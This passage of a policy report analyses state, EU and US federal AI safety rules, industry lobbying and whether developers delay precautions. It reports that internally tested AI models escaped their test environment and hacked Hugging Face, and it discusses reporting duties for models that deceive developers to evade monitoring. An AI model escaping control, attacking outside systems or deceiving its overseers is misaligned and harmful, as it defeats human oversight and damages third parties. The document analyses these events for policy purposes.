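| Deadline for reporting incidents | – | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

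Both laws list ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased model weights. Neither law sets a minimum standard for these measures, so a company that accurately described weak security and kept to it would comply.

New York's law is slightly more demanding. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York also requires large developers to register with the state, name their main owners and pay for the law's administration. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, so companies' duties may change.

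Earlier drafts of both laws were stricter. Drafts of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. They also required companies to publish their risk assessments for models used only internally. Companies now send California a confidential summary of these assessments instead, normally every three months. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

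New York's legislature had approved penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it only after lawmakers agreed to change it. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) also reports pressure from the industry.

The remaining penalties are small. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. In the two-period model, the prospect of a rule raises spending only if being unprepared would be expensive. SB 53 gave companies little financial reason to start costly precautions early, though a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

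### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

All the leading American developers except xAI had published their first frameworks by the Seoul deadline in February 2025, well before SB 53 took effect. This suggests that these developers were not waiting for California to settle its rules.

xAI, which had only a draft by then, published its full framework in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the bill. But the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began that same month, so California's law was at most one of several reasons.

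Lawmakers knew they were largely writing existing practice into law, but the California Legislature and the New York State Senate both state in their bills that some developers did not report enough. Anthropic also said in its letter that the requirements formalise what it and many competitors already did. In December 2025 it published a document explaining how it would comply with SB 53, and said it had followed many of the practices for years.

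SB 53 did add some duties. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must update those who do so every month on what the company has done in response. They must justify any significant change to their framework within 30 days. They must also assess the risks of models they use internally, which many voluntary promises had left out. SB 53 may have encouraged Anthropic to include some internal models in its public Risk Reports, since the company has to send the state summaries of such assessments anyway.

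These duties mostly take staff time. None requires a company to rebuild a data centre or hold back a product, so the law's first year shows little about whether companies had deferred their most expensive precautions, though it does show that they did not defer publishing frameworks. The two-period model predicts this, because a framework takes little work to write and a company could be fairly confident that a later law would accept it.

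### What happened after the veto

The 2024 veto of SB 1047 offers another test, because the bill had looked likely to become law. If companies had been waiting to learn which precautions it would require, they should have taken more precautions after the veto.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks about four months after the veto, but they had promised them at Seoul, before the legislature passed the bill. Anthropic's October 2024 revision came within weeks of the veto, but it loosened the company's promises as well as describing new filters. Neither change looks like the recovery in safety work we would expect if companies had been leaving catastrophic risk to future regulation.

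This test is weak because regulation was still possible after the veto. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California would not abandon its responsibility, and he appointed experts to advise on a new approach. Companies could reasonably expect another bill within a year or two, so a company that had been waiting for California's rules still had a reason to wait.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

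In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

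Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that the legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, to answer the bill's opponents. An earlier draft might therefore have covered the escape. Wiener told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

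In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

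Constantin reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules because of the hack, without waiting for California to act. OpenAI's request fits the collective action problem better than deferral, since the company now has strong reasons to pay for monitoring and would lose less if its rivals had to pay too. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation, or to shape an amendment that California was likely to consider anyway. OpenAI's definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an escape in which the model never threatened anyone else's systems.

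### Alleged breaches and enforcement

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, so the framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to stop the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, but it accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

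The dispute is about a sentence that OpenAI wrote itself. Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach. A court would have to decide what the company had promised before deciding whether it had complied, which makes a vague framework harder to breach than a precise one.

Outsiders may learn little about other possible breaches. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state must publish annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, but without naming companies.

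New York's law has not yet taken effect, so the state cannot enforce it, but it has begun preparing. The state's new oversight office made its first full-time appointment in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The oversight office has opened registration, and large developers must register by 1 January.

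### Whether copying existing practice is enough

A law that requires what companies already do can still be useful, because it can stop them from quietly dropping a practice when competition increases, and it applies to new companies that never promised to follow it. Anthropic made the first argument in its letter, warning that without SB 53, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

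*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, argues that the law should also produce evidence for better rules later. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while acting too late may leave society unprotected. Requiring companies to disclose their practices and giving officials the means to check them is meant to reduce both dangers. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group of experts that Newsom appointed and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is not a fully independent assessment of the approach.

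On this view, the government is postponing strict rules until it knows more. That is reasonable if companies take adequate precautions in the meantime, but SB 53 does not require them to. The report itself says California will need better outside testing, more complete information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research.

SB 53 also failed to prevent the kind of retreat Anthropic had warned about. Less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic itself dropped its implied promise to pause, citing competition as a reason. The law allowed this. It can hold a company to the promises in its framework, but the company may weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

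Making frameworks enforceable could encourage companies to promise less. A company can be penalized for missing a demanding standard it set itself, and it can avoid that risk by setting a lower one. The timing of Anthropic's revision fits this worry, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision since February 2025, months before SB 53 passed. A $1 million fine is also too small to explain much by itself. Damage to a company's reputation, or the use of a broken promise as evidence in a lawsuit, might matter more.

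The ratchet effect is a different worry because it concerns what companies do, not just what they promise. But lawmakers have not yet made the best existing practice a legal duty. Anthropic already had its ASL-3 filters when Newsom signed SB 53, and the law does not require anyone to have them. Lawmakers instead required a published framework, which most leading developers already had. A developer that improved its safeguards therefore had little reason to fear that California would immediately make them compulsory. But the law also gave companies with weaker safeguards no reason to improve them.

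### Stricter rules now under discussion

Both states are now considering measures closer to SB 1047. California has already returned to audits, a year after removing them from SB 53. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent organisations that verify it. Around the start of December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator proposed a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

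Hochul has said New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which resembles SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies can use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Under these proposals, outside audits are a good place to look for deferral. A developer that hires an auditor now cannot know whether New York will license that auditor or accept its methods, so early audits are less likely to count than early frameworks were. Six leading developers also promised independent audits in the White House plan of September 2026, so outsiders can check whether they keep that promise. If those companies postpone their audits until New York decides who may carry them out, but continue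 with precautions that the proposal does not cover, that would be evidence of deferral. They would probably gain little by waiting, however, because an audit costs far less than a scrubber or a secure data centre, and a company can hire a different auditor the following year.

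## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Developers do not yet know whether New York will require outside audits, or whose audits it would accept. In the European Union, they knew a year ahead when binding duties would start, but not exactly what they would require. The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, set 2 August 2025 as the start date for duties on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and left most of the detail to a Code of Practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final Code only 23 days before the duties began.

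In the two-period model, p was close to one for most of that year, but q, the chance that an early safeguard would satisfy the rule, was uncertain. Companies that thought q was low had a reason to wait for the Code.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act becomes law |
| March 2025 | The drafters publish a third draft of the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
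| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The last date, which comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, gives older models a two-year grace period.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act but did not change these dates, and the National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models continue as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments moved many of the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 and gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement. A company that prepared for the high-risk rules on the original schedule spent money 16 months earlier than necessary, which may make companies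 slower to prepare for the next European deadline.

### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have four further duties under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. It may threaten health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers more than catastrophic risk and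 sets no threshold for deaths or damage.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during drafting over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The final version requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three are central to most accounts of catastrophic AI risk.

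### The Code's safety and security chapter

The Code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and normally send the office a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced them.

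This is stricter than California's law and contains no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company defines acceptable risk for itself, as under the Seoul commitments. It must justify its definition to the AI Office and include a safety margin.

The security rules are more specific. A company must protect its model from insiders and from outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure already in place. It must also consider any other attackers it expects. The Code does not explicitly require protection against states, though Anthropic considers such protection necessary for the most dangerous models. A company can introduce its protections in stages as its models become more capable.

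Companies that had already invested in security did not necessarily have to start again, because the Code lists particular measures but accepts alternatives that achieve the same objectives. A company that chose different equipment in 2024 could still comply in 2025, which raises q. A regulator that specifies results and lets companies choose the methods can therefore reduce deferral even if it finishes the rules late.

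However, the Code may ratchet safety standards upward. It often requires companies to match the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. Once one developer shows that a better safeguard works, the AI Office could expect every signatory to use it.

The chapter also requires "appropriate" staff, money and computing power for managing risk, but sets no minimum amounts. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

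### What companies asked for

Companies began trying to influence these rules well before the Code. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time, using documents the magazine had obtained from the Commission, that OpenAI had urged officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in 2023 left out that classification and gave these models a separate, shorter list of duties. OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time.

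Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Their proposal resembled pre-emptive self-regulation, but the final Act kept the binding duties and let companies use a code to show that they complied.

AI companies then helped shape that code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through a survey open to participants in the process and through separate workshops for providers. This involvement could have made companies less likely to leave precautions to future regulation, since a company that knows what the drafters are considering can better judge which precautions will satisfy the code.

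In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They complained that its rules were unclear and overlapping. The Commission refused, though a year later the EU delayed the high-risk rules.

A company that was holding back safety work only because the rules were unclear would mainly want officials to finish the rules. A two-year pause would have given companies more time to prepare, but also politicians two more years to change the rules, as they repeatedly did with air bag rules. It therefore seems more likely that the companies asking for a pause wanted to avoid or postpone the cost of compliance than that they wanted certainty. However, most of the companies that signed the letter were not frontier developers, and many were more concerned about rules for other uses of AI.

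### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list.

Signing the code of practice had practical advantages. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that refused would not get the legal certainty that signatories did. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted to do more about catastrophic risk.

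Some companies signed the Code reluctantly. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google warned of unintended consequences from the Act. xAI said that the part of the Code dealing with catastrophic risk promoted safety, and was willing to accept it, but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and, like any company that does not sign, must show by other means that it complies.

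### Whether companies hurried releases

The grace period gave developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025. A model on the market by then did not have to comply for two years, which is longer than most leading models remain competitive. The Code also allowed a model released before the Commission published the safety chapter to serve later as a "safe reference model" without going through the chapter's full risk assessment, if it met certain other conditions. A newer model that was at least as safe could then qualify for lighter duties, such as less outside testing.

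Release dates are little evidence that the leading companies rushed to use the grace period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both just after the cut-off. A company that cared much about using the grace period would probably have tried to launch a week earlier. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day before the Commission published the Code, but the date alone does not show that xAI was avoiding the rules, because it was also competing closely with other developers and had reason to release the model as soon as it could.

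The exemption also had limited value for a company that planned to keep releasing models. It covered only the old model, so the company would soon need a framework and a reporting system for new ones anyway.

### A year of duties without enforcement

From August 2025 to August 2026, companies had legal duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes this as a year of "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office received information from companies and helped them improve their practices. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, saw these dealings from their side and calls the approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

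The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many of these companies had published only a brief summary of their training data, or none.

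The missing training-data summaries are the clearest sign that companies delayed something the Act required. Uncertainty about what to publish is a poor explanation, because the Commission had released a template in July 2025. Companies may have waited because nobody could yet fine them, or because the details could help copyright holders sue them. Some of their models may also have fallen under the grace period. The delay is weak evidence about how companies treat more important precautions, because a training-data summary does little to prevent a catastrophe.

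The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company more than the fine.

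These penalties encourage early preparation only if companies think the Commission will find violations. The drafters had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. If the company with $10 billion in revenue saw a 10% chance that the Commission would catch a violation and impose the maximum fine, its expected fine would be $30 million. That amount could pay for paperwork and some testing, but probably not for rebuilding a data centre.

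The hacks of summer 2026 quickly tested the new powers. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to Euractiv, whereas California decided that its law did not require a report. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. It also reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. One difficulty may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. However, the duty to assess risks explicitly includes risks that arise during development.

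In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their safety practices since the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

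### Whether companies waited for the Code

Leading companies already did some of what the Code required, at least according to their own documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Both findings can be true, because a company may mention a precaution in its policy without taking it as far as the Code requires.

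If companies had been waiting for the final Code before publishing safety frameworks, several new ones should have appeared soon after July 2025, but METR's list contained the same 12 companies in December as in March. xAI published its full framework a few weeks after the Code, but the approaching legal duty is enough to explain the timing.

Outsiders may not be able to see some of the new work. Mistral and IBM signed the Code but had no published framework on METR's list in December. They could have met the framework requirement without publishing anything, because signatories must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies that develop no models with systemic risk can also sign the Code without taking on the duties in its safety chapter.

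Anthropic added its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, before the Code was final. It retreated from an implied promise to pause in February 2026, when the European duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. The Code did not prevent this, since it lets companies revise their frameworks and the criteria they use to judge risk.

Companies did more after the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules, and Anthropic moved staff to security work and delayed training a model. But the hacks had happened only weeks before enforcement began and gave both companies an urgent reason to act, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much the threat of enforcement contributed.

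Security remains the precaution companies were most likely to have deferred, and they did not know the Code's final standard until July 2025. But the Code's flexibility made it less risky to invest early, and no public figures show whether security spending dipped before the Code and rose afterwards. The AI Office could ask for those figures. Companies that signed the Code should have at least some of the relevant records, because their senior managers must oversee the money, staff and computing power used to manage systemic risk.

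## The fight over a US federal law, and the money behind it

American AI developers have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government, but they do not have to publish what they spend on safety. The lobbying reports help show how hard a company is trying to influence federal rules. Readers usually have to infer what the company wants from its letters, testimony and draft bills.

### What lobbying records contain

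Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports on how much they spent, the subjects they raised and the offices they contacted. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company did not have to state whether it argued for stricter or weaker safety standards.

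The table gives totals in millions of dollars, compiled by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The first-quarter figures come from a summary by another campaign group, Tech Oversight.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 |
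| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to only $4.5 million, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined into one series.

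*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Nvidia's spending was seven times its 2024 total. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The largest totals are the hardest to interpret. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, trade, digital taxes and content moderation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts only AI-related work, and finds that clients of all kinds paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for it in 2025. But much of that work was on subjects that had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as data centres.

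Anthropic has asked for binding rules and has outspent OpenAI on lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safeguards, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### From licensing to federal override

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. Microsoft endorsed licensing later that month. A licensing requirement would have been much stricter than any AI rule now in force in the United States.

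Two years later, in March 2025, OpenAI made a very different proposal. Companies would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government, for example on testing, and in return be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI was asking for a federal override, a federal measure that cancels or blocks state AI laws. The proposal would have removed binding rules without replacing them.

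That spring, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a broader override, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

In December 2025, after Congress had also left an override of state AI laws out of its annual defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order against those laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and California's law took effect three weeks later.

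The order gave developers a reason to delay complying with California's law until the courts had ruled, but there is little sign that they did. Anthropic published its compliance plan that same month, and most of its large American rivals already had safety frameworks. Complying with this law was cheap, though, so a company would have saved little by waiting.

### Federal proposals in 2026

The White House then asked Congress for a law that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

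Amodei replied that testing for the most serious risks should be mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The detailed proposal Anthropic published with his essay would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase for repeated violations. Developers would also have to protect their whole development environment from thieves inside and outside the company.

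In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a narrower power to block models than Anthropic had requested in June:

| Subject | Anthropic's June proposal | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | When it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | When a court agrees that the model is likely, in the near future, to kill or badly injure over 50 people or do $1 billion of damage (the draft requires an "imminent risk") |
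| Sources of risk | Biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control |
| Outside evaluators | Publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports | Register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as this proposal | Override some, including California's SB 53 |

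The word "imminent" could matter most, because a model that made it easier to develop a biological weapon over several years might pose a significant risk without posing an imminent one. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is under current law. Other critics thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill.

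Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company would change the override clause and reconsider the risk thresholds. Amodei's November essay defended states' freedom to pass stricter laws, whereas the October draft would have overridden California's. The draft may have been an opening offer to legislators who wanted much less, and Anthropic may have thought no stronger bill could pass. Still, the company corrected its position only after the draft leaked and drew criticism.

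Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, objects to AI companies having any role in writing the rules. Critics of industry influence often speak of "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the officials who regulate them. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), he argues that the largest AI companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them.

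### Limits that developers would set themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed limits that would not require a law. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models. Each developer would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to cross it. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

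Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and said developers must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. But he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

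oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives an example. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss would have let all three through. It could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan instead wants to combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan asks other developers to cooperate but asks nothing of Congress, so the post complements Amodei's proposed law without settling what that law should measure. If legislators chose a different measure, developers that had organised their research around Kaplan's would have to adapt.

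Outsiders would also need to check the figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, and METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competition between developers, which is why a limit is needed, also makes the limit harder for the public to verify.

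Agreeing on limits without a law also carries a legal risk. In September, Altman promised to match commitments in Amodei's call for a slowdown. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally coordinated the slowdown. A company that fears such claims has a reason to prefer a federal law, which could require every developer to slow down without any agreement among them.

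### Election spending

Companies and their investors also spend money to help elect the people who will write the rules. Much of it goes through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot legally coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future is the largest AI network of this kind. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The network supports a single national framework. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promote them. On the other side, Public First Action and its associated super PACs support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, more than all six companies in the table spent on lobbying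 between April and June.

Meta has its own groups and set aside $65 million for state elections in 2026. Tech Oversight estimated early in the year that the industry had already given super PACs more than $190 million.

*Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an analysis of election records by The Intercept, which found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. Bores lost in June. He told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI, but other legislators may have concluded that sponsoring an AI safety law makes later campaigns expensive.

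The networks were more cautious in the autumn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

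Most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate the PACs backed most heavily in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The election results are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Democrats won across the country for many reasons. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) lists the cost of living, tariffs and the war on Iran among them. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). But the question combined the two subjects, and a voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no view on catastrophic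 risk.

### How likely stricter rules became

A strict federal law looked unlikely in early autumn. Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

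The most restrictive proposal also dates from September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

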